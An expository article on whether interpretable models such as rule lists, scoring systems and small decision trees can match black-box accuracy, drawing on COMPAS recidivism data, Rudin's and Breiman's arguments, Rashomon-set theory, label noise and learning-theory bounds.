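# Whether inherently interpretable models can match the accuracy of black boxes

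## What counts as an interpretable model, and how accuracy is compared

Machine learning uses computers to fit predictive rules to past examples. Some models are small enough for a person to read and check, such as a few if-then statements or a handful of points to add up. Others combine thousands or billions of numbers, and nobody can follow how an input leads to an output. Courts, lenders and hospitals use both kinds, so it matters whether readable models make more mistakes. Some researchers hold that readability does not reduce accuracy on the kind of records these institutions keep, others have measured a reduction, and others would keep the unreadable model and explain its outputs afterwards.

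A prediction that American courts already rely on makes the dispute concrete. COMPAS is a commercial tool that scores defendants for their risk of committing another crime. The news organisation ProPublica published the records of people in Broward County, Florida, who received a COMPAS score before trial in 2013 and 2014. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, took 6,907 of those records and searched for a short list of rules that predicts whether a person will face a new charge within two years. A typical result reads:

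- If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict yes.
- Otherwise, if the person is 21 or 22 and has two or three prior offences, predict yes.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict yes.
- Otherwise, predict no.

Such lists were right 66.5% of the time on average for people whose records were not used to fit them. That is only modestly better than the 54% a model would get by always predicting no new charge, since about 46% of the people in the data faced one.

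*Fast Sparse Decision Tree Optimization via Reference Ensembles* (McTavish, Zhong and colleagues, 2021) applied gradient-boosted trees to the same prediction task. This method sums many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. The ensemble had 100 trees, each up to three conditions deep, so working out one person's prediction by hand would mean checking up to 300 conditions and adding 100 numbers. Someone could do all of this and still have very little idea why the answer was yes.

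The accuracy lost by requiring an interpretable model, if any, is the gap in test performance between the best interpretable model and the best unrestricted model on the same task. Much of the disagreement about this gap comes from differences in which models people count as interpretable, which ones they count as best, and how they measure performance.

### Interpretable models, black boxes and explanations

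*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) describes an interpretable model as one "constrained in model form" so that it is useful to someone or respects what people know about the domain. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, doubts that any single definition could cover every field. For this dispute, the main points are that the constraints let a person follow how the model reaches each output and that the model is its own explanation.

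Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, put the same idea as an optimisation problem. Among the models f in some class, choose the one that minimises

average loss on the training data + C × interpretability penalty(f),

subject to any hard limits on its form. The loss counts mistakes, the penalty might be the number of leaves in a tree, and C sets how much accuracy one would trade for a simpler model. A penalty can never improve the best achievable loss on the training data. It can improve performance on new data, and that possibility keeps the dispute alive.

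Rudin points out that a "black box" may be a model too complicated for anyone to understand, like the 100-tree ensemble, or one that its owner keeps secret, like COMPAS. Publishing the COMPAS formula might end its secrecy, but publishing all 100 trees would do little to help readers understand the ensemble. Poor performance by a secret model is evidence about that one product, but only weak evidence about what complicated models can achieve.

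A post-hoc explanation is an account of a black box's output that a separate method produces after training. In Rudin's usage, it is typically a second model that reproduces most of the black box's behaviour. Post-hoc explanations are appealing because they leave the black box's accuracy unchanged. Whether they describe the black box accurately is a separate dispute.

### Three ways to understand a model

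Researchers had been calling models interpretable for years without saying in what sense. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, separated three senses of transparency that the word had run together:

- *Simulatability*: a person can take the inputs and the model and work through every step to the prediction in reasonable time. In effect, one can run the model in one's head.
- *Decomposability*: each input, parameter and calculation makes sense on its own.
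- *Algorithmic transparency*: people understand the training procedure, for instance because they can prove that it settles on a single solution.

The common families of interpretable model meet these standards to different degrees.

A decision tree sends each case down a series of yes-or-no conditions until it reaches a leaf, which holds the prediction. A rule list, like the one above, is a lopsided tree in which the conditions are checked in a fixed order and the first one that holds determines the prediction. Both are simulatable if they are small.

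A scoring system adds up a few small whole-number points, and the total indicates the risk. Angelino and colleagues describe one that other researchers had built from New York police records to predict whether a stopped person carries a weapon. It gives three points if the reason for the stop was a suspicious object, one for a suspicious bulge, and one for sights and sounds of criminal activity. The officer compares the total with a threshold. Scoring systems derive from linear and logistic regression, which multiply each input by a weight and add up the results, but they replace the decimal weights with numbers that people can memorise. They are simulatable, and each line can also be understood on its own.

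A generalized additive model, or GAM, sums one curve per input. A risk model might have one curve for age and another for blood pressure, and a doctor can plot either and see where the risk starts to climb. The explainable boosting machine (EBM) is a GAM whose curves come from boosting small trees, and it usually includes some two-input terms. GAMs are decomposable, but a large one is not simulatable, because few people could add up thirty curves in their heads.

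The k-nearest-neighbours method keeps the training cases, finds the k most similar to the new one and predicts the most common outcome among them. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) compares this style of explanation to the way doctors and lawyers check a decision against past cases. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, a benchmark of sixteen interpretable methods, classify it under algorithmic transparency. This stretches Lipton's term a little, because he meant the training procedure and nearest neighbours has almost none. The prediction procedure is clear, but nobody can hold 50,000 stored cases in mind.

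The black boxes are gradient-boosted trees, deep neural networks and random forests, which average many trees grown separately. The newest black box for data in rows and columns is the tabular foundation model, a network pretrained on many tables so that it can predict on a new one without further training.

Lipton's three senses do not seem to form a strict hierarchy, although *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) holds that a simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. Suppose a bank removes the column names from its data and fits a three-rule list to what remains. Anyone can apply the rule "if column 17 exceeds 0.3, refuse" without being able to say what it means. Lipton notes that decomposability requires inputs a person can understand individually, which rules out models built on anonymous or heavily engineered inputs. Even a familiar input can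 have a misleading weight. In Lipton's example of a linear model of flu risk, vaccination may appear to raise or lower the risk depending on whether the model also includes old age and weak immunity.

### Why every claim needs a size limit

None of these families is readable by nature. Lipton argues that a deep enough tree or a long enough rule list can be less transparent than a compact neural network. A theorem from McTavish and colleagues gives a sense of the sizes involved. They asked how deep a single tree must be before trees of that depth are at least as flexible, by a standard measure of the patterns a class of models can fit, as an ensemble of 100 trees of depth three. Depth 15 is always enough. A tree of depth 15 can have 32,768 leaves. It is a decision tree by any definition, and it is readable only in name. (The authors call their bound conservative, so a smaller tree may well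 do.)

Any single prediction from such a tree still passes through at most 15 conditions, so a person refused a loan could easily follow their own path. Lipton therefore distinguishes a model's total size from the work needed for one prediction. Someone checking the whole model for unfair or mistaken rules needs the total size to be small.

How small a model must be to count as interpretable is a matter of judgement. Rudin and colleagues cite the old psychological finding that people can handle about seven items at once, give or take two. Billa and colleagues capped their trees at depth six, which allows up to 64 leaves, because deeper trees would typically have hundreds or thousands of nodes. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) used a survey instead, measuring simulatability by the share of respondents who picked the right output for a formula.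 Most accuracy comparisons don't test people this way and just count leaves, rules or weights. A claim that decision trees match a black box is therefore incomplete without the number of leaves in the trees.

### Measuring error

Test error is the share of wrong predictions on cases left out of training. Researchers usually estimate it by cross-validation. They split the data into, say, ten parts, train the model on nine, test it on the tenth, and repeat until each part has been used once for testing.

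Error rate depends on the threshold between yes and no, so many studies report AUC instead. For a model that predicts who will face a new charge, AUC is the chance that it ranks a random person who did above a random person who did not, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUC can penalize very short models, because a rule list that outputs only yes or no leaves many pairs tied, even when its error rate is as low as any other model's.

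AUC also depends on who is in the sample. Rudin and colleagues mention a model for in vitro fertilisation whose reported AUC was inflated by many obvious cases. Suppose a model has an AUC of 0.70 on the patients doctors find difficult. If we double the number of negative cases by adding patients whose outcome is obvious, and the model ranks all of them correctly, its AUC rises to 0.85 even though the model is no more useful. Easy cases can also shrink the visible gap between two models, since both get them right.

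### Where the error comes from

The expected error of a fitted model has three parts:

error = noise + approximation error + estimation error.

Noise is the error that even the best possible model would make, because two people with identical records can go on to do different things. Approximation error comes from restricting the class of models. For example, the best three-rule list may be less accurate than the best function of any shape. Estimation error comes from limited data. With a few thousand cases, the fitting procedure will not find the best model in its class, and it is more likely to fit chance patterns in the sample when the class is more flexible.

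If both models use the same inputs, the noise is the same for both and cancels. The accuracy cost is then

The gap in expected error between an interpretable model and a black box is the difference in their approximation errors plus the difference in their estimation errors, where each difference is the interpretable model's error minus the black box's.

The first bracket is normally zero or positive, since the black box can represent more functions. The second is often negative. Suppose noise accounts for 30 percentage points of error, the rule list adds 2 from approximation and 1 from estimation, and the ensemble adds 0 and 3. Both then have an error of 33%. McTavish and colleagues report a similar result on the Florida data, where their small trees sometimes beat the ensemble on test cases. They attribute this to the trees' small size, which guards against overfitting.

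This split also suggests when a readable model will be less accurate than a black box. More data reduces estimation error for both but does not change approximation error, so a readable model that ties on 7,000 cases could fall behind on seven million. It does not have to fall behind if the true pattern is simple, or if the problem has a large Rashomon set (the many models that come within a small margin of the best) and some of the models in it are readable.

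The comparison can also mislead if the training algorithm searches its own model class poorly. Rudin and colleagues give an example from Monk 2, a classic test dataset. CART, a 1984 algorithm that grows a tree one split at a time without revisiting earlier splits, produced a tree with 16 leaves and 69.4% test accuracy. A newer algorithm that searches for the optimal tree found one with 9 leaves and 73.2% accuracy. Someone who had tried only CART might have attributed the shortfall to decision trees in general.

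### What a fair comparison needs

Both sides, then, need their best available method. Rudin objects to setting CART against a deep network of 2018 and concluding that interpretable models are less accurate, and the objection seems right. It applies in the other direction too. A set of results in *XNNTab* (2025), a paper proposing a new interpretable network, shows how far the choice of contestants can move the answer. The measure is macro F1, which balances false alarms against missed cases and averages over the classes, with 1 as a perfect score. On one of the seven datasets the models scored as follows:

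| Model | Macro F1 |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.358 |
| Decision tree | 0.932 |
| Random forest | 0.908 |
| XGBoost (gradient-boosted trees) | 0.974 |

The apparent loss of accuracy from using an interpretable model depends on which models are compared. Logistic regression scores 0.616 below XGBoost, while the tree scores only 0.042 below XGBoost and higher than the random forest. Only the comparison between the tree and XGBoost comes close to measuring the accuracy lost to interpretability, and only if the tree is small enough to read.

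Equal tuning also matters, because researchers who introduce a method have every reason to choose its settings carefully. Billa and colleagues gave each method at most 50 tuning trials per dataset and fold, under a common time limit. EBMs outperformed a neural GAM called IGANN, although the paper that introduced IGANN had found that it could beat them. Billa and colleagues attribute the reversal to the EBM settings in that paper, which allowed no two-input terms. They tuned methods more evenly, but their benchmark includes no black box, so it doesn't show how much accuracy any of the interpretable models gives up.

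The models should also see the same inputs, because the noise term depends on what the columns record. COMPAS and the rule list had different inputs, since COMPAS draws on a questionnaire of more than 130 items and the list uses age, sex and prior offences. But the list had the advantage of being fitted to Broward County records, whereas Angelino and colleagues used the COMPAS scores without refitting, counting medium and high scores as predictions of reoffending. COMPAS was right 66.0% of the time and the list 66.5%. This is good evidence that COMPAS adds little in Broward County. Their finding that rule lists match random forests fitted to the same data is better evidence on whether interpretable models can match black boxes in general.

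A comparison should report the size of a difference as well as the ranking. A method that wins by 0.001 on every dataset ranks first on all of them, but hardly anyone would give up a readable model for that gain. Billa and colleagues therefore ran one statistical test on ranks and another on the raw scores, where a consistent but tiny lead may not be significant. The difference of half a percentage point between the rule list and COMPAS is three or four people in a test set of 692, and the accuracy of each had a standard deviation of nearly two points across test sets.

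## The case that high-stakes decisions do not need black boxes

Rudin expects results like the tie in Broward County. She calls it a myth that there is *necessarily* a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, and the adverb matters. Her claim is mainly about data whose columns already mean something, such as age, income or number of prior offences. On such data, once someone has prepared the inputs well, she finds that neural networks, boosted trees and random forests often have no significant advantage over logistic regression or a short rule list. She accepts that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision, although she thinks some forms of interpretability are possible there without losing them. She also allows that some high-stakes problem might need a complete black box. After working on problems in healthcare, criminal justice, energy and credit, she had not met one.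 (That is the experience of a researcher who specialises in interpretable models, so her problems may not be a fair sample.)

The belief Rudin opposes often appears as a graph. DARPA, the American military research agency, printed one when it announced its programme on explainable AI, with accuracy falling smoothly as models become easier to explain. Rudin points out that the graph uses no data and its axes have no units. She also objects to the experiment it seems to depict, in which someone runs several algorithms once on a fixed dataset. In practice, people fit a model, notice faults in the data, correct them and fit the model again. If an interpretable model makes those faults easier to notice, interpretability could raise accuracy.

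### The New York power grid

Rudin's main example is a project with Con Edison, the company that runs New York City's power grid, to predict failures so that crews could make repairs in advance. The data included free-text trouble tickets, accounting records for cables going back to the 1890s, and reports from a new programme of manhole inspections. In an interview with Scallan (2026), in *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity*, Rudin recalls that she began with a black box and that it was "a disaster", because the repairs she suggested based on it made no sense. She then switched to very simple models and showed them to the power engineers, who helped her find faults in the models and the data. She says the simple models ended up much more accurate than the black boxes had ever been.

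The only figure is in Rudin's earlier paper, which reports that the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance on a fixed version of the data. Correcting the dataset and discovering false assumptions about how the data were generated brought a larger gain, though Rudin does not say how large. The team's most accurate predictors were small models with meaningful inputs.

This is decent evidence that readable models help people repair data, but weaker evidence that the final model has to be readable. Once the engineers have corrected the records, anyone can train a black box on them, and the 1% figure suggests it would do about as well as the simple model, or slightly better. Rudin herself sees a use for black boxes during development, to check what accuracy is attainable. A critic could therefore accept this account and still deploy boosted trees. The best reply is probably that records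 keep changing after deployment, so people have to keep finding faults in them.

### One-rule classifiers and the "illusion of progress"

The idea that simple models do surprisingly well is older than Rudin's work. Holte (1993), in *Very Simple Classification Rules Perform Well on Most Commonly Used Datasets*, tested rules that use a single column and ignore everything else. His program, 1R, tries each column in turn, divides numerical ones into ranges, predicts the commonest outcome for each value or range, and keeps the column with the fewest training errors. He compared it on 16 datasets with C4, then a state-of-the-art program for growing decision trees. These are six of his results, as the percentage of correct predictions on test cases:

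| Dataset | Always predicting the commonest outcome | 1R | C4 tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 54.5 | 73.4 | 73.6 |
| Breast cancer | 70.3 | 68.7 | 72.0 |
| Hepatitis | 79.4 | 76.3 | 81.2 |
| Mushrooms | 51.8 | 98.4 | 100.0 |
| Soybean diseases | 36.2 | 81.0 | 97.5 |
| Chess endgames | 52.2 | 67.6 | 99.2 |

Over all 16 datasets 1R was 5.7 percentage points less accurate than C4. Without the chess and soybean data, the difference was 3.1 points.

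In the breast cancer and hepatitis rows, the one-column rule did worse than always predicting the most common outcome, and the tree beat that baseline by less than two points. The two methods came close because neither predicted much better than that baseline. On the chess data, a tree that combined several columns was almost perfect, while a single column was nearly useless. Holte compared his rule with a decision tree, which is also interpretable, so he measured the accuracy lost to extreme simplicity more than the accuracy lost to interpretability.

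In *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress*, Hand (2006) picked ten datasets at random and looked up the lowest error rate reported on each. He then calculated how much of the improvement over always predicting the most common outcome could be achieved with linear discriminant analysis, an early statistical method that separates classes using a weighted sum of the inputs. On the Pima dataset, always predicting the more common outcome has an error rate of 35.0%, compared with 22.1% for the linear method and 19.8% for the best method. The linear method therefore achieves 12.9 of the possible 15.2 percentage points of improvement, or 85%. This was its worst result, and on most of the ten datasets it achieved over 90%.

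Hand explains this by diminishing returns. Suppose every input has a correlation of 0.5 with the outcome and 0.9 with every other input. By his formula, the first input explains 25% of the variation in the outcome. A second adds 1.3 percentage points, and no number of further inputs would raise the total above about 28%, because each new input mostly repeats the earlier ones. He thinks modelling works similarly, with the early, simple steps capturing the largest patterns and leaving less for complicated methods to add.

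He then argues that the remaining lead may not hold in practice. The people a model is used on may differ from those in the training data, the definition of the outcome may be partly arbitrary, and most studies assume that both kinds of mistake are equally serious. Researchers also get better results from methods they know well. Any of these problems could erase a lead of two points.

The comparison in Hand's table depends heavily on the choice of measure, though. On the Segmentation dataset, the linear method achieves 91% of the possible gain, yet its error is 8.3% against 1.4% for the best method, nearly six times as many mistakes. Hand credits a colleague with this point and replies that the extra mistakes still affect only a small proportion of cases. The strength of that reply depends on the consequences of those mistakes.

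Several statisticians replied to Hand in the same journal. Friedman (2006), in *Comment*, agreed that researchers oversell new methods but said that such methods can still be important progress. Stine, in *Comment*, had expected more examples of complex models failing in practice. Holte (2006), in *Elaboration on Two Points*, supported Hand with further evidence for simple rules, but pointed to a way of comparing classifiers when the costs of different mistakes are unknown, so a small lead can still be meaningful despite that uncertainty. Hand, in *Rejoinder*, conceded that there had been substantial advances, and that the ratio of error rates might be the right measure for reading zip codes, where the data hardly change over time. The data that courts and lenders use are less stable, which fits Rudin's argument. But the exchange took place in 2006, so it cannot settle how a linear model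 compares with black boxes built since.

### Rashomon sets

Why should simple models come so close so often? Rudin's explanation starts from an observation by the statistician Leo Breiman, who noticed that many quite different models usually fit the same data about equally well. He named this the Rashomon effect, after the 1950 film in which characters give conflicting accounts of the same crime. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, turned it into something one can measure. For a class of models F and a margin θ, the Rashomon set is

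R(F, θ) = { f in F : training error of f ≤ lowest training error in F + θ }.

The Rashomon ratio is the size of the Rashomon set divided by the size of F. Suppose F contains 100,000 decision trees. The best tree misclassifies 33% of the training cases, and 1,000 trees misclassify 34% or less. With θ at one percentage point, the Rashomon set has 1,000 members and the ratio is 1%. For classes with infinitely many models, the ratio compares volumes instead of counts.

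The argument that a large set is likely to contain a simple model rests mostly on counting. If 526 of the 100,000 trees are simple and scattered at random among the rest, each has a 1% chance of being in the Rashomon set, so the chance that all 526 miss it is about 0.99^526, or 0.5%. With a ratio of 5%, about 100 simple trees would give similar assurance, while a ratio of 0.1% would require more than 5,000.

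Once the simple class contains one good model, a guarantee follows for anyone who searches that class. The theorem uses the *true* Rashomon set, which applies the same definition to error on the whole population instead of the training data. If a simple model belongs to that set, then with probability at least 1 − ε over the draw of n training cases,

lowest training error in the simple class ≤ true error of the best complex model + θ + √(ln(1/ε) / 2n).

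With 7,000 cases and ε at 1%, the last term is 1.8 percentage points. The bound is fairly tight for a result of this kind, but Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can check whether the condition holds, because the true Rashomon set can't be computed.

They also call the random scattering artificial, because simple models might all lie in a region where the errors are high. This happened in Holte's chess data, where no single column came near the accuracy of the tree, however many good trees there may have been. A further theorem therefore assumes instead that every model in the Rashomon set has a simple model close to it, and that moving a short distance between models changes the error only slightly. A complex model well inside the set then has a simple neighbour that is also in the set. A larger set has room for more such neighbourhoods, so it contains more simple models.

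The remaining difficulty is how closely simple functions can approximate complicated ones. Semenova and colleagues list results on this, including one for step functions, which divide the space of inputs into fixed pieces and give one prediction for each, much as a tree does with its leaves. With N pieces and d inputs, the error bound shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/d). For ten inputs, halving the bound takes 2^10, or 1,024, times as many pieces. This is a worst-case bound and real problems may need far fewer pieces, but the theorem guarantees little about trees small enough to read.

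The evidence from real data is more encouraging. Semenova and colleagues fitted models of increasing complexity to 52 public datasets. Training error fell at first, then stayed roughly level while the Rashomon ratio dropped, so further complexity added many models but hardly any accuracy. They also found that different algorithms tended to perform similarly where the Rashomon set was large. This suggests that if several standard methods perform similarly on a dataset, it is probably worth searching for an interpretable model that matches their accuracy.

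### What noise does

*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) argues that noisy outcomes explain why data from courts, hospitals and banks would produce the large Rashomon sets that seem to favour simple models. For example, whether police arrest someone again within two years depends partly on whether that person finds a job, which the court record does not include.

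The simplest version of noise flips each yes-or-no outcome with probability r, independently of everything else. Let e be a model's error rate on the outcomes before any flipping. The model now appears wrong if it was wrong and the outcome stayed put, or if it was right and the outcome flipped:

measured error = e(1 − r) + (1 − e)r = r + (1 − 2r)e.

Suppose a black box has an error of 10% and a rule list has an error of 15%. If a fraction r = 0.3 of the labels are randomly flipped, the measured errors become 34% and 36%. The gap shrinks from five points to two because noise multiplies every gap by 1 − 2r. With a tolerance θ of two points, the rule list is now in the Rashomon set, although neither model has changed.

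Semenova and colleagues also describe a less direct way that noise leads to simpler models. Noise makes errors vary more from sample to sample, so training error becomes a worse guide to error on new cases. An analyst who uses cross-validation will notice this and move to a simpler class of models. In that class, a larger share of the models performs nearly as well as the best one, which makes it easier to find a good model that is simpler still.

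They tested the parts of this route separately. When they added noise to four real datasets, cross-validation selected shallower decision trees and, in a similar test, gradient-boosted ensembles with fewer trees. When they fixed the model class at sparse trees of depth four and flipped up to 25% of the outcomes in 12 datasets, the number of trees in the Rashomon set rose on average. They also proved that the Rashomon ratio falls as full trees get deeper, if each leaf of every good tree gets clearly more training cases right than wrong and the data include enough columns that predict so poorly that no good tree uses only those.

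The Rashomon ratio compares models only with the best one in the same class, so a high ratio does not by itself mean that a simple class is accurate. For example, if half the outcomes in a dataset are yes, a class containing only "always yes" and "always no" has a Rashomon ratio of 1, but both models are useless. The evidence that a simple class matches a black box comes from the analyst's cross-validation, which does not prove that the match holds beyond the particular data tested.

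### Whether noise removes the gap or hides it

The answer depends on where the noise comes from. Suppose it comes from chance in the world, such as whether a released prisoner finds work. The outcomes we care about then include that noise, so the two-point gap is the real one. The rule list makes 20 more mistakes per 1,000 people than the black box, and the 50 extra mistakes in the noiseless version never occur. Noise of this kind does remove most of the difference.

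Now suppose a clerk typed the wrong outcome in 30% of the records. The rule list still makes 50 extra mistakes per 1,000 people when judged against the correct outcomes, which are the ones we care about. But the test data contain the same typing errors, so the measured difference is only 20. Semenova and colleagues think real data contain both kinds of noise. They cite estimates that between 8.0% and 38.5% of labels in real datasets are wrong, though much of the work they cite concerns image collections, not court or medical records.

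The black box remains ahead in both cases, and with r at 0.3, detecting its lead takes at least six times as many test cases. Rudin tells Scallan that noise makes it statistically harder to tell simple models from complex ones, "which is why simple models are able to perform as well". That conclusion does not follow, because a test may fail to separate two models simply because it has too few cases.

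Rudin's stronger point concerns training. The formula treats both models as fixed, but noise in the training outcomes adds more estimation error to a flexible model than to a simple one. This lowers the black box's actual accuracy, which is presumably what she means when she says that noisy data "can't support that level of complexity".

Noise can also follow a pattern. If police make arrests more readily in some districts, recorded arrests are a distorted measure of offending. A flexible model could learn that distortion, and it would score well on test data distorted in the same way. Semenova and colleagues extend part of their theory to noise that varies with the inputs, but the single factor 1 − 2r no longer applies to everyone.

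They also say that the connection between noise and larger Rashomon sets rests mostly on experiments rather than tight theoretical bounds. Rudin goes further in the 2026 interview, saying that she and her collaborators have several results showing that simple models match complex ones "under very general conditions" when data are noisy. The 2023 theorems alone do not establish that claim.

### Existing and being findable

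All of these theorems concern whether a good simple model exists, not how hard it is to find. Semenova and colleagues note that the search for the best small tree, rule list or scoring system can be NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm solves every case in reasonable time. A large Rashomon ratio helps a little, because good models are then common and almost any method will find one, though it may be one that nobody can read. *On the Rashomon ratio of infinite hypothesis sets* (2024) argues that a large ratio also reduces the training needed to learn well.

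In practice the search is often manageable. Rudin reports that the algorithm behind the Broward County rule list found the optimal list in under a minute, and that another algorithm found optimal or nearly optimal scoring systems in a few minutes for problems with a moderate number of inputs. She accepts that interpretable models can take a lot of computation and expertise, and that many organisations have no one trained to build them. She thinks the effort is worthwhile for high-stakes decisions, because a flawed model costs more than the analyst's time.

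### A rule for deployment

Rudin proposes a law against deploying a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model with the same performance exists. Selling a black box in that case might count as false advertising. Because companies would lose licence fees, she suggests paying the developers of interpretable models a lump sum and releasing the models to the public. She warns that the rule could drive companies away from useful work if it applied too broadly.

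A rule against using a black box when an interpretable model with the same accuracy exists would be hard to apply. A seller can hardly prove that no such model exists, and a regulator can show that one does only by building it or finding someone who has. Whether two models are equally accurate also depends on the test. In a small, noisy sample, a two-point gap looks like a tie, so the rule would need a stated margin and a minimum number of cases. It also leaves open how much accuracy, if any, a court or hospital should give up when the black box is more accurate.

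Rudin offers a weaker rule that avoids some of these problems. Organisations introducing a black box would have to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. This would show how much accuracy the black box adds. But sellers might run the comparison themselves and put little effort into the interpretable models. Rudin expects the risk of public criticism to keep them careful, which seems plausible only if outsiders can get the data and try to build better interpretable models.

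The stronger rule still has supporters. *Interprétable plutôt qu'explicable* (Guillaud, 2026), a French blog post from November, quotes the journalist Nicolas Kayser-Bril, who shares Rudin's distrust of explanations for black boxes. Kayser-Bril writes that lawmakers could require operators of automated systems to use interpretable models, at least where these perform as well as black boxes. He thinks the obstacle is commercial, because nobody will pay for a short list of conditions that people can apply in their heads.

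## The case that interpretability costs accuracy

Leo Breiman wrote in *Statistical Modeling* (2001) that in prediction "accuracy and simplicity (interpretability) are in conflict". If he was right, a law that bans a black box only when an interpretable model performs as well would ban very few of them. Breiman had returned to university after thirteen years of consulting on problems such as forecasting ozone levels in Los Angeles. He found that statisticians started every paper by assuming an equation for how nature produced the data, and rarely checked how well it predicted. He estimated that 98% of them worked this way, and he wanted more of them to treat the process as unknown and judge a method by its accuracy on test cases.

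Breiman graded two methods. A single decision tree got an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, while a random forest got an F and an A+. His evidence was a comparison on ten datasets, including these six, with errors in percent:

| Dataset | Single tree | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 5.9 | 2.9 |
| Diabetes | 25.3 | 24.2 |
| Glass | 30.4 | 22.0 |
| DNA | 6.2 | 3.9 |
| Letters | 12.4 | 3.4 |
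| Handwritten digits | 17.1 | 6.2 |

On the letters, the tree made more than three times as many mistakes as the forest. On the diabetes records the gap was 1.1 points, which is closer to what Rudin would expect of medical data. On the breast cancer records, however, the forest's error rate was half the tree's. The trees were built with CART, the split-by-split algorithm that did badly on Monk 2, so a better search might have narrowed some of these gaps. Breiman was not hostile to trees, though, since he was one of CART's inventors.

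Breiman's explanation for the forest's higher accuracy starts from the Rashomon effect, in which many different models fit the same data about equally well. When he removed a random 2–3% of the training data, he could get a quite different tree with almost the same test error. Trees that differ this much make partly different mistakes, so a vote among 100 of them cancels some of the mistakes. Rudin argues that when many models are equally good, a simple one is probably among them. Breiman instead averaged over many models, which improved accuracy but left nothing a person could read. Both can be right about the same dataset, because a small tree may match every other single tree and still be less accurate than the vote.

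Breiman compared models on data from 155 hepatitis patients, 32 of whom died. Predicting that everyone survives gives an error of 20.6%. Logistic regression on all 19 inputs reduced this to 17.4%, and a random forest reduced it to 12.3%. He then gave the forest one input at a time and found that either of two inputs, alone, gave 14.3%. A forest with a single input is a curve that anyone can plot, so a readable model closes 3.1 of the 5.1 points between logistic regression and the full forest, leaving a gap of two points, or about three patients.

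Breiman knew which inputs to try only because the full forest had ranked them highest. Logistic regression had pointed to two others, which together gave an error of 22.9%, worse than predicting that everyone survives. He therefore advised aiming for accuracy first and then working out why the model succeeds. He thought people who asked for interpretability really wanted accurate information about how the inputs relate to the outcome, and that an inaccurate model was a poor source of it.

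Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, replies that after 25 years of more powerful computers, the conflict Breiman described has turned out not to hold in general. Computing power matters because an exhaustive search for the best small tree was infeasible for most problems in 2001. Breiman's table can't settle the question because it includes only one kind of interpretable model. Benchmarks that compare newer interpretable models with newer black boxes are a better test.

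### The DARPA chart

The idea reached a wider audience through DARPA. Its call for proposals of 10 August 2016, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, stated as fact that there is "an inherent tension" between predictive accuracy and explainability, and cited no study for it. The next day, in a slide presentation with the same title, the programme's manager, David Gunning, showed the chart that Rudin objects to. It plots about a dozen techniques by prediction accuracy and explainability. The slide labels the explainability axis "notional", meaning that the chart illustrates an idea, and the slides give no data for it.

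DARPA never really hid that the graph was notional. Gunning and Aha called it that again in a 2019 article, *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, and wrote more cautiously that there "seems to be" a tension. Later slides by Matt Turek of DARPA, *1. Explainable AI (XAI) 2. Evaluating Difficult Decision-making*, kept the label and dated the techniques to "circa 2016". DARPA also used the graph to show applicants what it wanted to improve. It funded research into models that would be easier to explain and still highly accurate, which would make little sense if the tension were unavoidable.

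### Why the larger class has the better best model

A stronger argument for a cost needs no data at all. Let H be every model a developer could use, and let H_I be the ones that someone judges interpretable. Every model in H_I is also in H, so

lowest true error in H ≤ lowest true error in H_I,

where true error means error on the whole population. In the same way, the tallest pupil in a school can't be shorter than the tallest pupil in one of its classes. Restricting the choice to readable models can leave the best available model unchanged or make it worse, and it can never make it better.

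The inequality compares the best models in each class, and nobody knows which ones those are. A developer has to pick a model using training data. Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, work out what happens then. They assume that the developer picks whichever model has the lowest training error. Let g be the largest gap between training error and true error for any model in the class. Then

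true error of the chosen model
≤ its training error + g
≤ training error of the best model + g
≤ true error of the best model + 2g.

The middle step holds because the developer chose the model with the lowest training error. So the estimation error is at most 2g, and with high probability g is at most roughly proportional to √(V/m), where m is the number of training cases and V is the VC dimension. The VC dimension is the largest number of cases for which the class can produce every possible pattern of yes and no. The rules "predict yes above age t" have a VC dimension of 1, because no choice of t gives yes for a younger person and no for an older one. If V is finite, g shrinks towards zero as the data grow, leaving only the difference between the best models. So with enough data, any loss of accuracy has to be on the interpretable side.

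How much data is enough? Take the earlier example in which a rule list (2 points of approximation error and 1 of estimation error) ties with an ensemble (0 and 3) at 33%. Suppose the tie occurs with 10,000 training cases and that estimation error shrinks with the square root of the number of cases:

| Training cases | Rule list error | Ensemble error |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 34.0% | 36.0% |
| 10,000 | 33.0% | 33.0% |
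| 1,000,000 | 32.1% | 30.3% |

A hospital with 2,500 records could correctly find the readable model two points more accurate, while an insurer with a million could correctly find it 1.8 points less accurate. More data cannot widen that loss beyond 2 points, the readable model's approximation error. When outcomes are noisy, the black box needs more data to overtake the readable model, for the reasons Semenova and colleagues give.

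Defenders of black boxes can answer the result in the first row by pointing out that a developer who may use any model may also use the rule list, which cross-validation would favour at 2,500 cases. The freedom to choose from all of H then reduces accuracy only when the developer occasionally chooses the wrong model. This seems to me the best version of the argument, and it's a case against legally requiring interpretable models. It doesn't justify leaving them untried, because a developer who only fits boosted trees isn't choosing from all of H.

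### When the constraint costs nothing

Dziugaite and colleagues conclude that almost any relationship between accuracy and interpretability can occur. When data are plentiful, requiring interpretability does not reduce accuracy if some interpretable model is about as accurate as the best model of any kind. When data are scarcer, the smaller class of interpretable models has lower estimation error, which can offset or outweigh the loss from approximation, as in the table above. They read the work on Rashomon sets as describing problems where the loss from approximation is small compared with the gain in estimation.

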